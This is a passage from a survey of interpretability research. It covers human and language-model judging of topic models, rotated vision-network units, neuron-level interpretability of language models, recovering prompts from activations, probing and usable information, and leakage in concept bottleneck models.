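### Philosophers reading philosophy

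If unfamiliar words are the problem, researchers can recruit readers who know them. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Their readers were philosophy undergraduates with training in the field. Five of them did a word intrusion task with four topic words and one intruder.

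The mismatch between C_v and human readers persisted. Top2Vec represents words and documents as points in the same space and lists the words nearest the centre of each group of documents. It had the highest C_v at every size (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found only 69% of its intruders, the worst result of the six. BERTopic also groups similar documents, but lists the words most typical of each group. It ranked fifth on C_v (0.52 to 0.62) and first with the students, who found 90% of its intruders. The rank correlation between C_v and word intrusion across the six models is −0.6. With so few models that could be chance, but there is no sign of the positive relationship that would justify using C_v.

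Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether some models had easier intruders than others. Students did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's words, and both Top2Vec and BERTopic had relatively easy intruders. Correcting for this did not change the order of the six models, and Top2Vec still came last.

Top2Vec did best on a new task, in which another five students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. Its topics share almost no top words, which presumably makes them easier to tell apart. A model's topics can thus be distinct from one another without being very coherent, and a reader who wants to use the whole code needs them to be both. The task was hard, though, and agreement among the students was only fair.

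### What readers bring to a list of words

Even a coherent word list can mean different things to different people. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), Hingmire, Li and colleagues asked 36 people to label topics, rate them on ten statements and explain their reasoning. The fifteen topics came from research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches and online questions about software design. Each person saw the five topics from one source.

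People tended to focus on a few words that stood out to them and then adjust their interpretation to fit the others. The words that stood out varied by reader. One person labelled a software topic about locks and threads "Operating Systems", after a university course, while another thought of databases. A reader of the research papers said they might have chosen a different label if one term had been higher on the list. Some readers connected a topic that included "russia" and "ukraine" with the current war, although they knew the Senate speeches dated from 2015 to 2017. That label is easy to produce and sounds plausible, but it would mislead a historian.

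Agreement across the ten statements varied widely by topic. It was excellent for a topic about student loans (0.96, where 1 is perfect) but poor for one about freedom and religion (0.45). It was moderate or poor for eight of the fifteen topics.

Hingmire and colleagues argue that coherence is a property of the words, while interpretability also depends on the reader's knowledge and circumstances. Their examples support the distinction, but their ratings suggest that the two usually go together. Across the fifteen topics, average agreement that the words had a connected meaning correlated at 0.87 with average agreement that the topic was easy to label. The same people gave both ratings, so a general impression of each topic may have inflated the correlation. Coherence may still be a reasonable first check on a topic, but it does not prove that two readers will understand the topic in the same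 way.

### Language models as judges

Language models can handle far more words than most crowdworkers know, so using them as raters might avoid the familiarity problem at little cost. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gave language models the same rating and intrusion tasks. The models' judgements correlated with people's more strongly than the existing automatic scores did, and the correlation was stronger for rating than for intrusion.

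Later results are less consistent. Hingmire and colleagues used the same kind of rating prompt with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and found no significant correlation between its ratings and any of their ten statements. When given a description of the data and a three-point scale, GPT-3.5 rated the student loan and freedom topics equally high, although people agreed about only one of them. The study covered only fifteen topics, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.

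*When Lexical Change Misleads* (Karakkaparambil James, 2026) studies topics whose vocabulary changes over time, as when a technology topic moves from "desktop" and "software" to "smartphone" and "app". Three people judged 120 such topics from two topic models and three collections. The rank correlation between an automatic coherence score and human coherence ratings ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-5.5 judged how similar in meaning each topic was at its beginning and end. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's on all three collections for one topic model (correlations of 0.50 to 0.72), but for the other the correlation was 0.45 on one collection and slightly negative on the remaining two. Each correlation is based on only 20 topics.

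Language model evaluations of topics can also vary with the task. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared language model ratings with language model intrusion results for 90 topic models on each of three collections. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. NPMI's correlation with the ratings was 0.55 on one collection, 0.23 on another and −0.34 on the third, LEGAL. No people took part, so the negative figure could reflect a fault in NPMI, in the language model or in both.

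Some checks on these judges are easy to pass. Tan and D'Souza (2025), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, inserted an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", into a topic and counted a success if the language model flagged that word, even if it also flagged others. This test can rule out bad judges, but a judge that passes could still disagree with people about ordinary topics, which rarely contain a word so obviously out of place.

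All these judges look at lists of words, while people who use topic models also rely on which documents the model assigns to each topic. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has a language model compare two topic models by how well their topics describe a given document. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) gave people a task close to real research. Each participant read seven documents and fifteen words from a topic, wrote a label for it, then judged how well seven other documents fitted that label and ranked them. If the topic is interpretable in a useful sense, this ranking should match the model's ranking of the same documents by their proportion of the topic. This tests the code directly, as Chang and colleagues' topic intrusion task did.

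Hoyle and colleagues tested eight topics from each of three models, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of US legislation. LDA, by then more than twenty years old, matched people's judgements best and BERTopic worst, with negative correlations for several BERTopic topics. BERTopic had come first on word intrusion in the philosophy study, but the two studies used different texts and had people judge different things. A model that lists clear words for a topic can still assign documents badly. BERTopic puts each document in a single group, so it may leave out documents that people think belong to a topic.

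NPMI could not identify the topics on which people and the topic model agreed. Its correlations with that agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.01, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Language models given the same task as the people did better. The strongest on Wikipedia, Qwen-2.5-72B, reached 0.48 when judging fit, while a single person's results correlated at 0.41 with those of the other participants. On the legislation, the correlations were 0.22 for Qwen and 0.09 for a single person. At best, a language model can stand in for one person. Hoyle and colleagues see this as the method's main limitation, because a strong sign of a bad topic is that several people interpret it differently.

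## Rotated vision networks: the same information in less interpretable units

In most of the comparisons so far, the codes differed both in how much information they kept and in how they arranged it. In a trained vision network, researchers can vary the arrangement alone by changing only the coordinates of one layer, then count how many units still match something people have a word for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

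### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau and colleagues first needed a score that was practical to compute for every unit. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map. The researchers compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

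For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the region M where the unit was above that level. If L is the region labelled with a given concept, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

with both sums running over the images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and a unit that passes for several concepts gets only the best match. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

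A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of networks. They also had people check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters had agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. Other raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of those units and the human-written one for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method also misses any unit that responds to something Broden has no label for, so a low count could partly reflect missing labels.

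### Turning the axes

Let f(x) be the list of 256 activations that this last convolutional layer computes at one position of an image. Bau and colleagues replaced it with

r = Qf(x)

where Q is a rotation matrix drawn at random. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and no old unit dominates.

Multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation exactly, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The rotated layer therefore contains the same information about the image and about every concept as the original, by the invariance result in the background section. It is also just as useful for classification, because if g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) gives the original answer for every image.

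The full rotation cut the number of detectors by 80%. The number would have stayed about the same if single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, as earlier researchers had concluded. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors decreased as the rotation grew. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

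One of their examples may explain the earlier conclusion. After the rotation, the images that most strongly activated one combination of units consistently showed heads. The combination looked like a good head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Someone who looked only at the top few images could easily have missed the difference.

The formula g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation by hand, so it doesn't establish whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then reset and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% in the original network to 51.9% after retraining on the ordinary layer and 51.7% after retraining on a rotated one. The difference of 0.2 percentage points between the retrained networks is tiny compared with the loss of detectors.

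So neither the total information in a layer nor the layer's usefulness to the rest of the network determines how interpretable its units are. The rotation preserves the concepts. If unit 12 detected cars, the rotated layer still contains the same detector, along the direction given by column 12 of Q. Anyone who knew Q could recover it, and a probe trained on labelled cars could probably get close, but a person examining the rotated units one at a time would not find it. The original layer may also hold concepts along directions that match none of its units, and the dictionaries of directions in a later section are meant to find these.

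### Why the trained axes are special

For a purely linear network, the result would be strange. Let W₁ be the weights leading into a layer and W₂ the weights leading out of it. Then

W₂W₁ = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)

so a network with rotated units computes the same function with equally good weights, and training would have no obvious reason to prefer either version.

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and it does not commute with rotation. Take two units with values 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the values become 2.83 and 1.41. ReLU changes neither, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 again. The choice of axes changes what the network computes, so training has to find axes that work.

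This also suggests why a unit might specialise. Suppose a car adds 2 to a unit's input and grass subtracts 2. The unit outputs 2 for a car on a road but 0 for a car on grass, so the next layer can't detect the car on grass from this unit. Giving each concept its own unit avoids the problem. But sharing a unit does little harm if two concepts rarely appear together, so the argument only implies that units tend to specialise.

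It also does not explain why the concepts are ones that people can name. Whether they are seems to depend on the training task. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, while networks trained to recognise scenes, which contain many objects, had more object detectors than those trained on objects. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. This fits the account above, but they did not test it directly.

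### Whether better networks have clearer units

A rotation is artificial, and trained networks could still become more interpretable as they get better at their tasks. Network Dissection partly supports this. Among networks trained with labels, ResNet had the most detectors and AlexNet the fewest, and networks with more object detectors tended to classify new kinds of images more accurately. But the score counts concepts per layer, so a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, many more detectors appeared but accuracy hardly changed. VGG, rather than ResNet, had the most detectors as a share of all units.

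Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people about individual units instead. The nine networks they chose had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants took the two-choice test described in the slider section, with nine strongly activating and nine barely activating reference images for each unit. About 30 people judged each of 767 units.

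People were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks' classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and made no difference to these scores. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When the reference images were synthetic ones, made to activate the unit as strongly as possible, people did worse, and there were signs that more accurate networks were harder to interpret.

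The 80% is also less impressive than it looks, because the two images people chose between were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using images from the 99th percentile of activation. These are still strong examples, but performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Many participants seem to have understood the images that activate a unit most without understanding how the unit behaves in general.

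The test's rankings of networks are unreliable, too, because of the process-of-elimination flaw that Colin and colleagues later found. Their own tests, which avoid the flaw, also found no significant link between interpretability and performance. Across six vision models, how well people could locate a unit's response had a rank correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects. With only six models, the tests could miss even a fairly strong trade-off, but a strong positive link looks unlikely. Interpretability did correlate with how closely the broad similarities between things in a model's representations matched those people perceive, at 0.84 on one dataset.

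The two studies disagree about whether a unit is clearer when its response is concentrated in one part of the image. Colin and colleagues found that this concentration was the best predictor of clarity, while Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship. One likely reason is that Colin and colleagues compared whole models and tested units from sparse autoencoders, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the networks' own units.

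### The return to neurons in 2026

By 2023, many researchers had given up on interpreting networks unit by unit. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

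In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples, retrained Inception v1 with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the small ones had coarser units, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. These results fit Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that size alone doesn't affect interpretability. They fit less well with the same group's finding that newer designs were no more interpretable than GoogLeNet, though that study averaged over many layers and used outside participants.

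In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in a layer that applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately, so the argument about special axes applies to these neurons too. Their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

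These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself" as well. This will look like a single job to someone who knows the history, but might not to someone who saw only the final examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The summary also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

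Predictions are harder to adjust after the fact. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "sailing" would rule out most random text. A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activation word by word where it was highly active. Replacing a disabled neuron's values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

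In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

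In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times, so this is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron contributes only one concept. Researchers at the same company do not all describe neurons this way. Three months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

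Single neurons also have practical limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect this if no single neuron lined up exactly with harmfulness, but the labels would give the classifiers an advantage in any case.

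Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, a reader would have to examine many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

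## Language model activations: when the whole input can be recovered

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, which kept its information fixed because a rotation can be undone. The layers of a language model may all carry the same information without such an intervention. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different activations, so the activations identify the prompt. At every layer, the mutual information between prompt and activations then equals the entropy of the prompt, which is its maximum. The amount of information therefore can't explain any difference in how easy the layers are to interpret.

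### Why two prompts almost never collide

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They split a prompt into tokens and compute an activation for each token at each layer. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

Several steps in a transformer lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors. For example, normalisation rescales a vector, which discards most of the information about its original length. But the set of possible prompts is finite, and the proof shows that these steps almost never give two different prompts the same activation.

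Take two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s;θ) be the last token's final activation in a model with weights θ. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. The usual components of a transformer make h a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, which has no area. Random starting weights land in such a set with probability zero.

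One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the union of the collision sets for all pairs still has measure zero.

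Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision remains zero after any fixed number of gradient descent steps. A step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with no volume, such as the collision set. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two words the same starting vector.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that "invertible" applies only to inputs made of real tokens. Arbitrary vectors fed into the model can produce nearly the same output as a prompt without resembling the prompt.

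### Rebuilding the prompt

SIPIT, a recovery algorithm by the same researchers, needs the model and the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position, runs the model on each, and keeps the token whose activation matches the given one. It then repeats this for each later position, with the tokens already found held fixed. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, whereas trying whole prompts could take V to the power T. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

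On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts taken from encyclopedia articles, web text and code. They compared all 5 billion or so pairs in six models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end.

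### What rounding changes

The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that rounded weights form a finite grid, so the argument about training no longer strictly applies. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit *weights*, but a model with 4-bit weights can still compute fairly precise activations.

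If prompts are long enough, some of them must share an activation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number takes 16. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this argument doesn't show that ordinary texts share activations. It also doesn't apply to SIPIT, which uses one activation per token.

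Some short prompts also have nearly identical final activations. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the last token of a sequence is repeated once more. They proved that the final activations of the original and extended sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was already near the limit of machine precision for strings of about 50 ones. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. A model can't answer two prompts differently if their final activations are identical, and Barbero and colleagues use this to explain some failures at counting and copying.

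Rounding also matters if the person recovering the prompt uses a different number format from the original run. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), TinyLlama's activations for the same input in two 16-bit formats were 0.92 apart by the last layer. That is larger than the smallest distance between different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, though the models differ and most prompts are much further apart.

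It seems reasonable to treat the activations as lossless for ordinary prompts. Layers could still be ranked by how far apart they keep the closest prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues found that these distances usually grow with depth, but von Strauss found that activations also get longer with depth. The separation stays roughly constant relative to their length.

### The same problem for probes

Researchers who use probes had already met this problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, considered BERT, a language model that computes each word's activation from the whole sentence. They assumed, without proving it, that no two of these activations are ever identical. The sentence S and its activations can then be computed from each other. If T is a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, the data processing inequality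 applies in both directions and gives

I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S))

So BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On this view, a probe only gives a lower bound on that information, and a more powerful probe is always better because its bound is tighter.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than a fixed vector for each word does, yet the probes' estimate of that information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract information that was there. They concluded that the field should study "ease of extraction" instead of the amount of information.

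In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for two layers of ELMo, an earlier language model.

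| ELMo layer | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Second | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The nonlinear probes memorise random tags so well that their high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy is slightly higher for the first layer, but selectivity is clearly higher for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe can score well there by memorising the tags of individual words.

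Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a measure shouldn't penalise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective on another test. Researchers still use control tasks, with labels designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe couldn't beat its control just by detecting the position. All 50 of its main probes beat their controls.

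The other approach is description length, from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y. If they share a probe that gives label y the probability p(y|x), Alice can send all the labels in about

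L = −Σ log2 p(y|x)

bits. In the online version, she sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them retrain the probe on everything sent so far.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. With one code, the probe gives both answers a probability of 50% for the first 100 labels, which takes 1 bit per label. After that, it gives every correct answer a probability of 99%, which takes about 0.0145 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. With another code, the probe needs 600 labels to get equally good, so the total is about 606 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the first code is much easier to learn from.

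### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition of information. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules available to a reader. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input, and gives a probability to each value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

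H_𝒱(Y|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)]

(strictly an infimum, since there may be no single best rule). H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity when the reader sees no input. The usable information is

I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X)

The rules in 𝒱 must always let the reader ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. It equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible rule, and R² times the variance of Y if the rules are linear with Gaussian noise of fixed size.

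Xu and colleagues' main example, encryption, shows how much the reader matters. Suppose an army will be ordered to attack or retreat with equal probability, so the order Y has an entropy of 1 bit. A spy intercepts the order, which was padded with random characters before being encrypted with a public-key cipher, so that the spy can't encrypt both possible orders and compare the results. The encrypted text X determines the order, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit regardless of who is reading.

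| Reader | What the reader sees | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with the key | Encrypted text | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Spy without the key | Encrypted text | about 1 bit | about 0 bits |
| Spy without the key | Decrypted text | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Decryption gave the spy a bit of usable information without adding any mutual information. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to a reader who could have done the processing without help. Similarly, code B from the background section gives a linear reader a bit about colour only after someone else has undone the XOR.

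A model's activations resemble the encrypted order, with the model's weights as the key. Anyone with the weights can run SIPIT to recover the prompt from the activations, but a person can't read the prompt just by looking at several thousand numbers per token.

Usable information can differ between layers even when total information doesn't. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on the language model Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of its answer remained. The probes' error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the top third.

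*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a probe's score needs a floor, set by what simpler information already predicts, and a ceiling, set by what the full input could predict. It builds on an earlier method that asks what a deep layer H adds to the word vectors B:

I_𝒱(H→Y|B) = H_𝒱(Y|B) − H_𝒱(Y|B,H)

This requires one probe trained on B and another trained on B and H together. By this measure, deeper layers add more information about grammar than separate probes had indicated. A separate probe gives a deep layer a lower score for making word identity harder to read, even if the layer has added information about context.

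### Could the reader be a person?

Xu and colleagues remark that decryption helps a human reader, but their experiments use machine predictors. To measure usable information for people, a researcher could ask participants for the probability that an input has some property, both with and without the code. The researcher would then compare the average −log2 of the probability they gave to the right answer in each condition.

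If the property holds for half of all inputs, a person without the code has 1 bit of uncertainty. A participant who sees the code, reports 90% confidence in each answer and is right 90% of the time has 0.47 bits left on average, so the code supplied 0.53 bits. If the participant reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the average rises to 1.42 bits, which is worse than having no code. The formal definition rules out this kind of loss by letting the reader ignore the input, but real people may not know when to do so. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that even for machine readers, the score for a single example can be negative.

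The idea is close to the score that Barez and colleagues define as accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without it, but also takes confidence into account. The result would depend on who the participants were, how much practice they had, how the researchers displayed the code and which property they asked about. The definition also refers to the best rule available to the reader, while researchers running an experiment observe only the rules people find, so the experiment would tend to underestimate what people could learn to do with more training.

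I think we can treat a person as the limited reader on these terms, which would put human tests and probes on the same scale.

It would still measure only prediction. A participant might learn to predict a property from a coordinate without being able to say what the coordinate stands for.

### Present but not used

Information can be easy to extract from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and observing how the model's word predictions change. To remove part of speech, for example, the researchers delete the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict it. They then pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions hardly change, the model probably wasn't relying on the property they removed.

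Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score for a property did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words. Their method deletes directions, which can damage other information that shares them, and the property may survive in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier cannot find.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap without removing anything. In one setting, a language model had to pick the right value from among competing ones. On trials where it chose wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

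## Concept bottleneck models: extra information hidden in labelled codes

Concept bottleneck models can use information that the labels on their codes don't describe. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older two-stage design for image classifiers and gave it this name. The first stage scores a list of named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape. The second predicts the class, such as the species of bird, from those scores alone. People choose the concepts and label the training images with them, so the designers know in advance what each coordinate is supposed to mean.

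A person should then be able to see which concepts a prediction depends on and correct them. If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken a flaw in an X-ray for a bone spur, they can change the bone spur score, and the model will update its estimate of how severe the arthritis is.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished first stage. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

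label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The table shows error rates for the birds. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

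On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. Joint training looks best of the three in both columns. But a concept counts as correct if its score falls on the right side of a cutoff, and the exact score can carry other information.

### Room for a species in a yes-or-no score

A hard concept is either 0 or 1, so it carries at most 1 bit. A soft concept is a probability, which has 101 possible values when written to two decimals, from 0.00 to 1.00, and so can carry up to log2 101, or about 6.7 bits. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits, so two soft concepts can carry more than enough information to do it.

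The scores can carry extra information and still be right about their concepts. All ten values from 0.90 to 0.99 indicate that a concept is present, and the choice among them can carry another 3.3 bits about anything.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Those two concepts can't tell the animals apart, but suppose the first stage produces these scores:

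| Animal | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every score is on the right side of the cutoff, and the second stage can learn that a higher score for fur means a cat. Joint training favours this arrangement. Lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the concept loss by ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054 nats. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the total loss rises by about 0.0005. If cats and dogs are equally common, telling them apart lowers the label loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more than a thousand times as much.

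Extra information hidden in a labelled code is called leakage. A person who reads "fur: 0.95" will take the number as the model's confidence that the animal has fur, when it also partly encodes the class "cat".

### Concepts that should not have helped

Leakage also occurs when training does not reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They trained the two stages sequentially, so the first stage was trained without the odd/even labels. They also removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made both concepts false for every image. The true concept values therefore carried no information, and predictions based on them would be right 50% of the time, but the second stage was right 69% of the time.

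The scores helped because they reflect how far an image is from a boundary, such as the one between 4s and everything else. A 9 may be closer to that boundary than a 0 is, even though neither is a 4. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as projecting the image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the structure of the data. In this case, the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone could predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

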